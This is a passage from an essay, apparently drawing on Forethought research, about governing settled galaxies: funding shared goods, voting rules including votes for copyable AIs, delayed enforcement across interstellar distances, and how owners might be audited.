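If the negotiators could predict perfectly who would accept which deal, they could write a unanimous contract that includes everyone who cares about the shared good and leaves out everyone else. Nobody would refuse by mistake, so the contract would no longer be fragile.

Mara can foresee this. If she alters her mind beforehand so that she no longer cares about the shared good, the negotiators will leave her out. The others will still fund it, as she wanted before the change, and she will keep her galaxy for private projects. Everyone who cares about the good has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody will be left to sign the agreement.

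The negotiators could announce in advance that the contract must include everyone who has ever cared. If Mara changed her values after that, she would refuse to sign and the deal would collapse, so her present self has a reason not to change. But she could alter her values before the announcement. The two sides would then race to commit first, and Forethought suspects this problem may have no solution. The problem depends on technology for editing values, but a world that can settle galaxies might well have that technology.

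A tax avoids the race if everyone owes the same amount regardless of what they value. Mara could not reduce her bill by changing her values.

### Cooperation with people too far away to meet

Owners might also contribute without enforcement if they accept a theory called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe may contain enormous numbers of beings who reason as Mara does but are too far away for her to affect. Evidential decision theory tells her to treat her own choice as evidence about theirs. If she spends a dollar on the shared good, many of them probably do the same, and she values what all of them create. If she spends it on simulations of herself, she values only the matching dollars of her exact copies. Forethought suggests that her dollar could be evidence of more than 10³⁰ dollars of shared good. She would no longer gain by free-riding, because her refusal would be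 evidence that the others refuse too. Even a single ruler of Earth would have a reason to contribute. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) says that functional decision theory and some versions of causal decision theory also support such cooperation. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that followers of standard causal decision theory will not cooperate with beings they cannot influence, because they consider only the effects of a choice. Philosophers have not settled which decision theory is right, and nobody knows how closely the choices of distant minds would match. Forethought's writers disagree about how large the multiplier is, so a treaty should not rely on it.

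### When pooling does not help

The huge gains from pooling come from linear preferences, but people today do not behave as if they had them. Someone who gives 5 per cent of her income to charity rarely gives much more after learning that charities are far more effective than she thought. If people always devote a fixed share to moral causes, pooling changes nothing, because they do not spend more on the shared good when it becomes cheaper. Such people also need pooling less, because without any tax they would give 5 per cent of 20 billion galaxies, or a billion galaxies, to moral causes, whereas people with the preferences in Forethought's model would give none.

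Under other preferences, many owners who cannot pool their money can spend less on a shared good than a single ruler would. Suppose that 100 people share all wealth equally, and that each person's satisfaction is the square root of their private spending plus a tenth of the square root of total spending on the shared good. Acting separately, they spend 0.01 per cent of their wealth on the shared good. A single ruler who owned everything would spend about 1 per cent, because one person runs out of rewarding private projects sooner than a hundred people do. If the hundred act together, they spend 50 per cent.

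A single ruler can give more to a shared good than a group that coordinates. If 100 people control 250 galaxies, and each wants one and has little use for a second, they will keep 100 and give 150 to the shared good. A ruler with the same tastes would keep one and give 249. But if all 8 billion people had these tastes, dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among them would leave 12 billion for shared purposes without any tax.

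Forethought expects linear preferences to dominate anyway, partly because easily satisfied people would sell most of their galaxies to people who always want more. If sales were banned, the easily satisfied would keep their galaxies and might give the surplus away. The case for taxing owners is therefore stronger where people may sell freely.

Pooling also requires people to share some values while still wanting different things for themselves. If they shared all their values, they would spend everything on the same goal without a tax, and if they shared none, they would have nothing to fund together.

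People who agree only partly may form coalitions smaller than all of humanity. Forethought's example is a nationalist who values private projects at 1, benefits to the nation at 0.01 and a good that all humanity shares at 0.0001. Pooling with the nation's billion members is worth a billion × 0.01 = 10 million per unit contributed, while pooling with all 10 billion people is worth 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million. The nationalist therefore prefers the national project, and so do the other members of the nation. Pooling moves resources from very personal goals to more widely held ones, but these may still be much less widely held than the goals all humanity shares.

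The goals people share could also be worthless or cruel. Forethought mentions societies that agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave huge regions of space as nature reserves when private enjoyment would have had some value. In the model, a goal that everyone holds very weakly can receive nearly all resources, so a mild common taste for revenge could do far more damage after pooling than before. Forethought thinks such cases are unlikely to dominate, because most people's values do not directly oppose one another. It also worries that a coalition with a common goal is easier to threaten, since a blackmailer need only find one thing that all the members hate. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering may reasonably think that risk outweighs the gains.

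### People who do not want the shared good

Some people will object to paying even for a good cause. Suppose that Mara's neighbour cares only about his own projects and not about distant happy civilisations. A tax to fund those civilisations would take part of his galaxy and give him nothing he values, even if it made everyone else a thousand times better off. In an 1896 essay quoted in DBx's *Quotation of the day* (2017), the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell called it "a blatant injustice" to force people to pay for activities that do not serve their interests or that directly oppose them.

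*Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023) explains that Wicksell wanted parliaments to vote on each project together with a way of dividing its cost, and to proceed only if everyone, or nearly everyone, agreed. If a project is worth more than it costs, some way of dividing the cost leaves everyone better off. Wicksell expected people to approve more public projects under this rule, because nobody would fear having to pay for other people's benefits. He also recognised that a minority with a veto might obstruct useful projects.

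Under Wicksell's rule, only people who value the shared good would pay, so the neighbour in the galaxy example would be exempt. The others would lose very little, since they would still gain 900-fold if a tenth of the million owners paid nothing. Nozick similarly advised people who want to give to ignore the few who refuse. The refusers he had in mind are not free-riders, because they "don't care about the ride at all".

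Sincere objectors are hard to tell apart from Mara, who does care but wants to be excused. She can lie if the tax office takes people at their word, and even if it can read minds, she can change her values and then tell the truth. Nozick doubted that many people would want to free-ride when each gift helps a separate person, but in Christiano's kingdom every dollar helps a separate peasant and the nobles still keep their money. An exemption for sincere objectors therefore brings back the problem the tax was meant to solve. Forethought acknowledges that governments make people pay for things they do not value, but still considers taxation the best available method.

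A treaty could make this less unfair by keeping the tax low. At 1 per cent, the neighbour loses a hundredth of his galaxy and the others become 11 times better off. But with linear preferences, each further percentage point gives everyone who values the shared good another 10 times what they started with, so the majority would always want to raise the rate. The limit would have to be written into the neighbour's title to his galaxy, so that an ordinary vote could not change it.

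The treaty could also let taxpayers choose where their money goes. Italians can direct 0.8 per cent of their income tax to the state or to one of several religious bodies, and they pay the same amount whatever they choose. Under a similar rule, the neighbour could support any cause with enough other backers, and Mara could not reduce her bill by pretending to have no values. Someone who cared only about private projects would still lose, but nobody would have to pay for something they considered evil.

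Before anyone owns the galaxies, drafters could instead set aside 2 billion of the 20 billion for shared purposes and divide the rest, so that each person receives 2.25 galaxies rather than 2.5. Nozick's objection to compulsion concerns people who are already entitled to what they hold, and nobody is yet entitled to these galaxies. The neighbour could still complain that his share was smaller than it might have been, but he would not be taxed. The reserve could also supply the matching fund that quadratic funding lacks. People would still disagree about how to use the shared galaxies, because all 8 billion would have a claim on them.

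## What is decided jointly, and by whom

If 8 billion people own 2 billion galaxies together, they need a rule for deciding how to use them. They also have to decide which choices about privately owned galaxies a group should make. Owners who are accountable to nobody can harm one another, and a group can harm its members by outvoting them or never reaching agreement.

### When a group should decide

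James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock modeled this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers a person who has to choose a voting rule before she knows which votes she will win. She faces two kinds of cost, and both depend on how many members must agree.

External costs are what a member loses when the group makes decisions she dislikes. They would be enormous if any single member could act for everyone, as in a town where each resident could order road repairs at public expense. They fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because she can veto anything that harms her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number who must agree, and very steeply near unanimity, where each member can withhold consent until the others pay for it. The best rule minimizes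 the sum of the two costs.

Suppose that Mara belongs to a league of 100 galaxy owners and expects these costs, in invented units:

| Owners who must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total | Total if deciding costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 51 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 26 |
| 67 | 12 | 15 | 27 | 13.5 |
| 80 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 7 |
| 95 | 1 | 40 | 41 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

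With ordinary decision costs, the best of these rules requires 80 owners to agree and costs her 25. If she loses 20 when every owner acts alone, the league should leave the matter to individual owners. If she loses 30, the league should decide it, but only under a rule that requires 67 or 80 votes, because a bare majority would cost her 35 and a 95-vote rule would cost her 41. People therefore cannot judge whether to hand a matter to a group until they know which voting rule the group will use.

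Buchanan and Tullock expect people to demand near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and less agreement for routine business. The model gives no special reason to choose 51 per cent as the threshold. Mara's league might set its timetable for radio messages by simple majority but require 95 votes to redraw a border.

The model works best when nobody can predict who will be on the winning side. Buchanan and Tullock admit that it has little relevance to a society divided into lasting blocs, one of which starts with a clear advantage, because that bloc has no selfish reason to accept fair rules. AIs that expected to outnumber people could form such a bloc, as could a few very rich owners. People would therefore find it easier to agree on voting rules before they know which groups will be powerful.

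### What cheap negotiation would change

*The Coasean Singularity* expects AI agents in markets to greatly reduce transaction costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that each person has an AI representative that knows their wishes in detail and can negotiate with millions of others at once. Obadia (2026) describes a similar future in a research plan for ARIA, a British government research agency.

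The last column of the table shows what would happen if such representatives cut the cost of making decisions to a tenth. The best rule would require 95 votes instead of 80, which would give Mara more protection against unwelcome decisions, and its total cost to her would fall from 25 to 5. A matter that costs her 20 when owners act alone would then be worth deciding jointly.

If negotiating took less effort, private deals would also be easier to make, which would weaken the case for collective decisions. If owners could bargain away most of the harm they do to one another, the cost of leaving the matter to them might fall from 20 to 3, and the league would again have no reason to take over. If reaching decisions took no time or effort, the best rule would be unanimity, which is hardly different from a contract because everyone must consent.

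AI may not make decisions that easy, because part of the difficulty is strategic. Under majority rule, a member who demands too much for her vote gets nothing, since the others can turn to someone else, but under unanimity they need her vote. A faster AI negotiator doesn't change that, and it might help her hold out more skilfully.

### The lowest level that contains the effects

A majority takes 501 people in a group of 1,000 but only 51 in a group of 100, so small groups usually reach decisions with less effort. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter by Buchanan and Tullock, derives a rule for the size of a group from this. A group should admit more people only as long as the harm that they and the existing members do to each other outweighs the extra effort of deciding together. A family's choices about schooling affect the family most, the neighbourhood somewhat and distant families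 very little. National control of schools therefore needs a stronger justification than local control.

Applied to space, the rule gives different answers for different decisions:

| Decision | Who feels the effects | Lowest level that contains them |
|---|---|---|
| The layout of a city | Its inhabitants | The city |
| Which solar collectors may shade others | Everyone who uses the Sun's light | The solar system |
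| The use of a galaxy's central black hole | Settlers throughout the galaxy | The galaxy |
| Experiments that might cause vacuum decay | Every galaxy within reach of the bubble | All settlers, under one rule |

Goldstein and Salib imagine a similar hierarchy, in which governments that cover more of space demand less of their members. Forethought adds that some public goods, such as scientific research and defence against aliens, may need taxes and votes on a galactic scale.

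Small units have a further advantage if people can move between them. Bad government can then harm a resident no more than leaving would, and she has less reason to spend years arguing with stubborn neighbours. Moving is practical between habitats around the same star, but much less so between galaxies.

An assembly could govern the solar system as events arose, but many galaxies are too far apart for that, so people would have to agree on rules for them before launch.

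The principle does not define what counts as an effect. Drafters would first have to decide whether an objection such as the neighbours' dislike of Mara's pageants gives outsiders a vote. If it does, no level below the highest will ever be sufficient.

### Separate holdings or a common one

The drafters also need to choose a starting point. They could give people separate holdings and let them pool what they like, or start with a common holding and divide it later.

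Two participants in the online debate about owning galaxies disagreed over whether to start with individual or shared control. The first wanted each person to have an allotment over which they had more say than the rest of humanity. Owners could agree to set up shared projects, and if these were projects people would choose on reflection, the participant expected little difference from a system that created them directly. The second replied that most of the universe has no borders yet, and that nations already treat space and the open ocean as shared. This participant thought people would probably learn to coordinate from almost any starting point, but that some coordination failures might be permanent. Even a very small chance of that seemed to them a good reason to start with shared control.

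A holdout problem shows how far the two starting points converge. Suppose that 100 people own separate regions of one galaxy, and that building a giant computer around its central black hole requires the consent of them all. The builders would pay up to 200 for it. Sixty owners would lose 1 each from the project and forty would lose 2.5 each, for a total of 160, so the remaining 40 could be shared to make everyone better off. But nobody can see what another owner would lose, so the sixty can also claim 2.5 each. If they do, the claims total 250, which is more than the builders would pay, and the project is abandoned.

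Owners have some reason to be honest, since a false claim might prevent a deal that would benefit them. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) shows that this reason disappears as the group grows, because one person's answer hardly affects the outcome. Lehrer and Neeman conclude that bargaining in very large groups either changes almost nothing or forces some people to accept a loss. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) had already proved, under mild conditions, that when everyone must consent, the chance of approving a worthwhile project falls towards zero as more people take part.

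American oil fields had this problem for more than a century. When several companies drill into one field, each has reason to pump quickly before its neighbours take the oil. They would all do better if they ran the field as a single unit and divided the proceeds. Lehrer and Neeman cite research finding that, as late as 1975, up to 60 per cent of fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were not fully unified, although the industry generally agreed that unification was efficient.

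A common holding can get stuck in the same way. Suppose that the 100 people own the whole galaxy jointly, that every change needs unanimous consent, and that Mara would pay 40 for a region of her own. The other 99 would lose 30 in total, but if each can plausibly claim a loss of 0.5, they will ask for 49.5, which is more than she would pay, and the trade will fail. Under unanimity, regions tend to stay as they started, whether private or common, so the claim that the two starting points converge fails in both directions.

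Majority rule would let the league use its common holding. Members could approve the computer and divide the 200 equally, giving each member 2. Sixty members would each gain 1 and forty would each lose 0.5. But 51 members could also approve a project from which they each gained 1 and the other 49 each lost 3, even though the total loss would far exceed the total gain. The league would need a rule between majority rule and unanimity, such as the 80-vote rule in the table.

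Krier suggests two ways to deal with holdouts among separate owners, both of which introduce some joint government. In the first, the owners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the least they would accept, and software makes a single offer at a common price. In the example, satisfying everyone would take a price of 2.5, so the deal would still fail. If the club settled for 2, forty members would lose, and any of them could stop the deal by entering an absurd figure. The club therefore works only if its members have promised to accept some prices they dislike. The second is a regular tax on whatever price an owner claims. At 5 per cent a year, someone who demanded 100 for consent worth 1 would pay 5 every year. This would discourage exaggeration, but someone must have the power to collect the tax.

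Convergence is more plausible if superintelligence lets people prove what they want. Lehrer and Neeman accept that suitable payments are easy to design when everyone's gains and losses are known. Participants in the galaxy debate imagined owners who redesigned their minds so that others could verify their statements. The sixty owners could then not pretend to lose 2.5. But Mara could still truthfully announce that she would refuse unless she received most of the surplus, and others could do the same.

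Whether separate or common holding is the better default depends on the resource. Separate holding suits choices whose effects stay inside one galaxy. The Sun, Mercury and the galaxies set aside for shared purposes are better held in common, because if they were divided among separate holders, holdouts could block almost any project. Common holding needs a voting rule that doesn't require unanimity, and strong protection for anyone the majority might exploit.

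### Whether democracy would still work

Buchanan and Tullock model how many members of a group should have to agree to a decision, but not who should be a member. Goldstein and Salib defend democracy for the far future by asking whether each of the standard arguments for it would still hold after advanced AI and the settlement of space.

Transformative AI weakens the argument that people should decide jointly because a majority is more likely to be right than one person. If 1,001 voters each have a 55 per cent chance of being right and judge independently, a majority of them will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Salib expect better technology to make individual predictions so accurate that voting adds little. Shared technology could also stop voters' judgements from being independent. If every voter follows the same AI adviser, which is right 90 per cent of the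 time, the majority will also be right 90 per cent of the time, however many people vote.

They think the argument from public goods still holds. A leader who wants to stay in power has to satisfy enough supporters. Suppose she can either divide 1 million units of revenue among them or spend it on a public good worth 5 to every citizen. If she needs only 1,000 supporters, she can pay each of them 1,000. If she needs 5 million, each would get only 0.2, so the public good is a better way to keep their support. This matters for shared goods that galaxy owners want but would rather not pay for.

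Democracy can also make promises credible. Rich people who fear a revolution may offer to share their wealth, but they can withdraw the offer once the danger has passed. If they extend the vote instead, the poor can keep taxing them. This argument depends on a threat of revolt, which AI police might remove. Goldstein and Salib consider this uncertain, because new weapons might make ordinary citizens more dangerous, and poor AI agents might have reasons to demand redistribution too.

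A related worry is that a state funded by taxes from AI will no longer need its citizens. Goldstein and Salib answer that citizens who own the AIs could withhold the revenue, much as workers can strike now. If a single company owned all the AIs, the majority could vote to take its profits. Both answers depend on the AIs obeying their owners or the law rather than whoever runs the government.

The best argument for democracy may be that it allows error correction. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing the ideal policy. This is more valuable when policies are uncertain and rulers might live for thousands of years. However, voters cannot recall a probe already travelling at nearly the speed of light, so the argument supports democracy in the solar system much better than it supports an early vote to launch probes.

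Democracy helps people with different values to compromise, and Goldstein and Salib expect the need for compromise to grow as enhanced humans, digital people and many kinds of AI live together. But Buchanan and Tullock's analysis suggests that a diverse society should decide fewer things jointly than a uniform one, because very different members find it harder to agree and have more to fear from one another's decisions.

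### Voters who can copy themselves

Elections depend on nobody being able to manufacture voters. People cannot easily do this by having children, because raising a child takes years and the child may grow up to disagree with its parents. But if AIs could vote, an AI's maker could run a million copies with exactly the political views she wants. Copying would do more damage in an election than in a division of resources into equal shares per head, because a million extra votes could decide a close contest and give the winner control of everything.

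Goldstein and Salib concede that this could break democracy, because whoever bought the most computing power would win. They discuss several remedies:

- Deny the vote to AIs that only carry out one person's wishes, since they would repeat that person's vote.
- Cap the combined votes of all AIs.
- Limit how fast AIs may reproduce.
- Require random political variation, or basic liberal values, in every new AI.

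If AIs' combined share of the vote were capped at one third, 80 billion AIs voting alongside 8 billion people would have a twentieth of a vote each. The cap protects humans, but any AI faction could still gain votes at other AIs' expense by copying itself. Randomly varying the political views of new minds would weaken this incentive. If 60 per cent of a million new voters agreed with their maker and 40 per cent opposed her, she would gain a net 200,000 votes instead of a million. But officials would have to inspect new minds' political opinions, and a duty to install liberal values looks much like the indoctrination that liberals object to elsewhere.

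Goldstein and Salib would write such rules into a constitution so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them. Which rules are fair depends on whether the AIs have interests that matter morally. *How to make the future better* predicts that almost all future beings will be digital. With full voting rights, they would soon control nearly every decision, but denying them the vote might leave almost everyone under a government they did not choose. The essay leaves open whether a digital copy of a human should count as a human or as an AI.

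### Votes by person and votes by stake

Companies avoid the problem of copied voters by giving votes to shares. If Mara's league gave one vote per galaxy, she would gain no votes by copying herself. But an owner of 60 galaxies could then outvote 40 people with one each. With one vote per person, those 40 could vote to divide the large owner's galaxies among themselves.

Krier would decide commercial questions, such as what a delivery company pays to use a street, by what people are willing to pay, and questions about a community's values by giving everyone an equal vote. It is hard to decide which questions are commercial and which are about values. For example, the owner of 60 galaxies would call a tax on galaxies a commercial question, while everyone else would call it a matter of justice.

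The league could instead require both a majority of people and a majority of galaxies. In the Council of the European Union, most laws similarly need the support of 55 per cent of member states that together contain 65 per cent of the population. With a double majority, neither the large owner nor the forty could exploit the other. Either could still block the other, so the rule suits decisions where doing nothing is safe.

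The voting method can also change the outcome. Suppose 40 per cent of voters want to leave a shared galaxy as a nature reserve, 35 per cent want dense settlement and 25 per cent want sparse settlement. If each voter names one option, the reserve wins, although 60 per cent want people to live there. Under approval voting, voters can support every option they find acceptable, and one of the settlement plans would probably win. *How to make the future better* notes that hardly any major institutions have adopted the better methods, because a new method changes who has power. It suggests testing methods in realistic simulations before founding new institutions.

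### Advice, representation and extrapolated wishes

AI could also take over part of the decision-making. An adviser leaves the final choice to the voter. MacAskill wants governments to make superintelligent advisers widely available so that citizens can defend their share of power, and would like those advisers to challenge selfish requests as a person of good character would. Krier imagines AI representatives that would do more, agreeing to deals without asking their users about each one. Krier expects a representative's understanding of its user to remain imperfect and thinks it should change as the user changes.

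Coherent extrapolated volition would act on what people would want after much longer thought. One participant in the discussion of AI 2040 suggested a cautious version, in which the AI would simulate a person's reflection many times and act only where nearly all the simulations agreed. Instead of adopting the tastes of the wiser, simulated versions of the person, the AI would ask them how they would help the present one by her own standards. If Mara came to oppose animal suffering in 98 of 100 simulations but devoted her galaxy to music in only 50, the AI would prevent the suffering and let her decide about the music.

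A participant in the galaxy debate accepted such predictions as a temporary measure but denied that they could overrule the real person later. Suppose the AI runs Mara's galaxy on its prediction for a thousand years while she studies and enhances her mind. If she then asks for something else, her request should outweigh the prediction, because the model's authority came from her. The participant added that she must first have had enough opportunity to mature. This condition gives a great deal of power to whoever judges her maturity. A guardian who disliked her request could always say she was not ready, and one who approved it too soon might hand the galaxy to someone a cult had manipulated.

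The objection is strongest for Mara's own galaxy. In a shared galaxy, her mature wishes are only one claim among billions, and extrapolating wishes does not remove the need for a voting rule. Someone still has to decide whose wishes the AI extrapolates, whether copies count separately, and what happens if people still disagree after reflection.

### Deciding now or after a long reflection

If people expect to become wiser, they could postpone the largest decisions. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), propose a long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before spreading across the stars.

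Goldstein and Salib suspect that such a period of reflection would be illiberal in practice. Free societies keep growing, and at 3 per cent a year an economy becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years. People could not spend two centuries preparing for that change unless someone first prevented it. If the reflection means only the ordinary debate of a free society, it has been going on for centuries, and Goldstein and Salib don't see what its supporters want to add. A superintelligence could do millions of years of reflection in an hour, but people would have to obey its conclusions or remain free to reject them. Goldstein and Salib prefer to let it argue its case like anyone else, and admit that it might persuade few people.

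Their objection is strong against a halt to all growth and weaker against a delay in launching probes to other galaxies. A 200-year delay would put only about 600 galaxies out of reach, and the economy could keep growing for decades before it used all the Sun's output. After that, the ban would hold back anyone who wanted more energy, and the objection that it is illiberal would be stronger. But a launch also takes galaxies that everyone else might have claimed, so a group has good reason to control it. Goldstein and Salib's argument from error correction also supports a delay, because later voters could lift a ban but could not undo a launch.

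Goldstein and Salib make a similar charge against viatopia, MacAskill's name for a society that is well placed to reach an excellent future, even if it does not yet know what that future is. He suggests that such a society would have, among other things, abundance, a low risk of catastrophe and better collective decisions. Under his formal definition, its expected value must be at least 50 per cent of the value of a guaranteed best outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small, well-meaning group that could seize power and would then have a 20 per cent chance of reaching that threshold. A liberal society would be certain to reach 45 per cent. If failure is worth nothing, the coup has an expected value of only 10 per cent, but it offers the only chance of viatopia.

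The example is a good reason not to maximise the chance of crossing a threshold. It does not show that viatopia requires a coup, because viatopia is defined as a goal, and people can pursue a goal while still considering what happens if they miss it. Someone who compared expected values would choose the liberal society, even if it were certain to reach only 15 per cent.

A time limit could reduce the danger that a period of reflection becomes permanent rule by whoever supervises it. *How to make the future better* recommends that major new laws expire unless people renew them, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. It also describes Intelsat, an international satellite network that began in the 1960s under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. The founders began negotiating permanent terms five years later. For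 digital people who think a thousand times faster than humans, 19 calendar years would feel like 19,000, so the essay suggests that laws could instead expire after a fixed amount of computation.

The voting rule for renewal would then determine whether supporters or opponents of a ban on launches have the advantage. If the ban needs 80 per cent support to continue, slightly more than a fifth of voters can end it, whereas if it continues until 80 per cent vote to lift it, the same share can keep it in place indefinitely. Under either rule, one group that launched in secret could end the delay for everyone.

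## Monitoring and enforcement across space

Forethought uses two imaginary traders to show how distance makes agreements hard to enforce. Earl lives on Earth and wants more copies of himself to exist. Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy and wants hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. They agree that Earl will run hedonium on some of his computers and that Andy will run copies of Earl on some of his. If Andy runs hedonium instead, Earl may never find out, because the two kinds of computer look about the same from space. Even if he does, the news reaches him more than 2 million years late. Earl can then stop running hedonium, but Andy has already benefited from what Earl ran without keeping his side of the agreement, and other people may keep trading with Andy until they hear that he cheats.

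### When punishment comes too late

A simple calculation can only illustrate how patient Andy would have to be to keep his promise, because it assumes constant yearly amounts and certain detection. Let g be what he gains each year by cheating, b what he loses each year once Earl stops cooperating, T the delay in years, and r his discount rate. At r = 0.01, he values a gain next year about 1 per cent less than the same gain now.

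1. Over the first T years, his discounted gains add up to g(1 − e^(−rT))/r.
2. After that, his discounted losses add up to b·e^(−rT)/r.
3. Cheating does not pay if the losses are at least as large as the gains. The r cancels, which leaves

b·e^(−rT) ≥ g(1 − e^(−rT))

If b equals g, this requires e^(−rT) to be at least one half, so rT can be at most 0.69. With a delay of 2.5 million years, r must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per year. The table applies the same condition to shorter distances.

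| Where the other party lives | Delay | Highest discount rate at which cheating does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest star | 4.24 years | 16% a year |
| A star 70 light years away | 70 years | 1% a year |
| The far side of the Milky Way | 75,000 years | 0.0009% a year |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 0.00003% a year |

If the punishment also has to travel, for instance because Earl stops sending Andy new discoveries, the delay doubles and the highest tolerable discount rate halves. Harsher penalties help little, because Andy heavily discounts a delayed penalty. A penalty 1,000 times as large as the gain raises the highest tolerable rate only about tenfold.

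Digital people who expect to live for billions of years might not be impatient at all, but discounting can also represent the chance that a relationship ends, as Kinateder (2009) points out in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*. If Andy sees more than a one-in-3.6-million chance each year that Earl's society will collapse or lose interest in the deal, he has the same reason to cheat as an impatient person.

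*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) proves that cooperation can survive such delays if news always arrives within some fixed number of rounds and the players are patient enough. The method splits one long game into many separate ones. If news takes up to nine rounds, the players treat rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and react only to what happened earlier in the same game. By the time they move again in that game, they all know what happened in its previous round. This works only if the players care enough about what happens ten rounds later. For players in the Milky Way and Andromeda, with one round a year, the next round of the same game would be 2.5 million years away.

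Kinateder's own example is more encouraging. Several players cooperate until they learn that someone has cheated. Each gets 3 per round while everyone cooperates. A lone cheat gets 4 at first, then 2 while only some of the others know, and 1 once they all do. If everyone learns of the cheating at once, cooperation lasts as long as players value the next round at least 33 per cent as much as the current one. If one of the others learns a round late, the requirement rises to 41 per cent. However long the news takes to reach the rest, the requirement never exceeds 50 per cent, provided that at least one other player sees the cheating immediately and reacts. A prompt witness nearby can therefore make up for very slow news elsewhere, but between galaxies nobody lives close enough to be that witness.

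History suggests a much shorter limit for governments. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a nineteenth-century ship took to sail from England to Australia. In three months, light covers a seventeenth of the distance to the nearest star. Longer-lived rulers or AIs might manage longer delays, but the delay to Andromeda is 10 million times the historical limit.

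### Why neighbours could not simply invade

Suppose Mara's neighbours learn that she is running the suffering simulation and decide to stop her by force. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours considers three weapons that two technologically mature galaxies might use in a war under known physics, and concludes that the defender has a strong advantage.

Lasers powered by all the stars in a galaxy might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet. On Wiblin's figures, that would blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, and the victims would have no warning because no signal could reach them before the beam did. But attackers in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could still hit a star, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that had since changed course at random.

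Projectiles can carry sensors and correct their aim on the way. However, a projectile travelling at 90 per cent of light speed arrives more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch, so the defender may have a very long time to prepare. The defender can then make it miss with a slight push, which takes far less energy than the launch did.

An invasion fleet would have to slow down on arrival, and its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. The fleet would then be millions of light years from its own supplies, fighting an opponent whose entire industry was nearby.

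These advantages protect Mara from people who want to rescue her victims as well as they protect her from robbers. An attack would probably use more resources than the attackers could gain, and everyone would benefit from stopping her, so each neighbour would prefer that another attacked. The laser is particularly bad for a rescue because it would kill the victims along with their owner.

Defence may be less dominant than this suggests. A swarm around a star is the most efficient way to collect starlight, but it cannot dodge an attack. A cautious owner would have to break up the swarms and scatter their fuel among moving habitats, which would be less efficient. Owners who keep their swarms could have them destroyed, and that threat might deter some crimes even if conquest is hopeless. Attack and defence are also more evenly matched inside a galaxy, where information is decades or centuries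 old rather than millions of years old. The analysis also leaves out weapons based on undiscovered physics.

If Wiblin is right, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Rules about who may settle, and on what terms, therefore have to be in force when the probes leave.

### Who would run the audits

Mara might accept a limited audit in exchange for a cheaper title, which would at least let others see what she was doing. Participants in the debate about owning galaxies disagreed about who could run such an audit.

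Neither Mara nor her rivals would accept the other side controlling the sensors. Mara could leave the computers that run the simulation unmonitored or feed the sensors false data. A rival could use the sensors to steal her secrets or invent a violation as an excuse to seize her galaxy.

A group of auditors would be harder to corrupt than a single one. Different parties could each appoint an auditor, and the auditors could inspect at random, check one another's results and divide custody of sensors and evidence so that none of them could alter the record alone. The participant who described this design still expected problems. Auditors can collude, and a clever owner can look for places their instruments don't cover. Inspecting a whole galaxy might also be very expensive. Above all, the design needs a balance of power, because Mara can ignore the auditors' findings if nobody can force her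 to comply, but auditors strong enough to force her are on their way to becoming a central government.

Nuclear safeguards have faced several of these problems on Earth. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the nuclear material that states declare against its own measurements, and uses seals and cameras between visits. It aims to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, because a state might turn that much into a bomb within weeks. In the 1980s Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme at a site that inspectors were visiting, and they discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the response.

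The agency's one-month target is based on the sound principle that inspectors should detect a violation before the violator can finish it. At the scale of galaxies, this principle rules out any inspector who has to send for help, because the help would arrive too late.

Coverage also has to be much better for some dangers than for others. AI 2040 proposes that the United States and China jointly audit AI chips and, according to Astral Codex Ten, estimates that they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. That might be enough if the missing chips are too few to train a dangerous system. But auditors who missed 1.5 per cent of the stars in a galaxy like the Milky Way would overlook 1.5 billion of them, and a single laboratory at one of those stars might be able to cause vacuum decay.

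Monitoring can also produce false alarms. If auditors checked 20 billion galaxies once a century and wrongly accused one honest owner in a million, they would make 20,000 false accusations every century. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies players who see one another's actions only imperfectly. They cooperate while a running statistical test looks for cheating, and punish once the test indicates cheating. The paper proves that cooperation can last if the players can control both the rate of false accusations and the rate of missed violations. Such tests collect evidence over many rounds, so they can catch a trading partner who cheats a little every year, but not someone who needs to break the rules only once.

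According to the participant who first proposed the audits, an AI could carry them out better than a committee. Mara and her neighbours would jointly approve the design of an auditor that is motivated to stay neutral and intelligent enough to notice attempts to fool it. The auditor might even be part of the mind of the galaxy's ruler, who could then sign a statement that others knew to be true. Mara would have good reason to accept the auditor, because people would trade more readily with her if she could prove her honesty.

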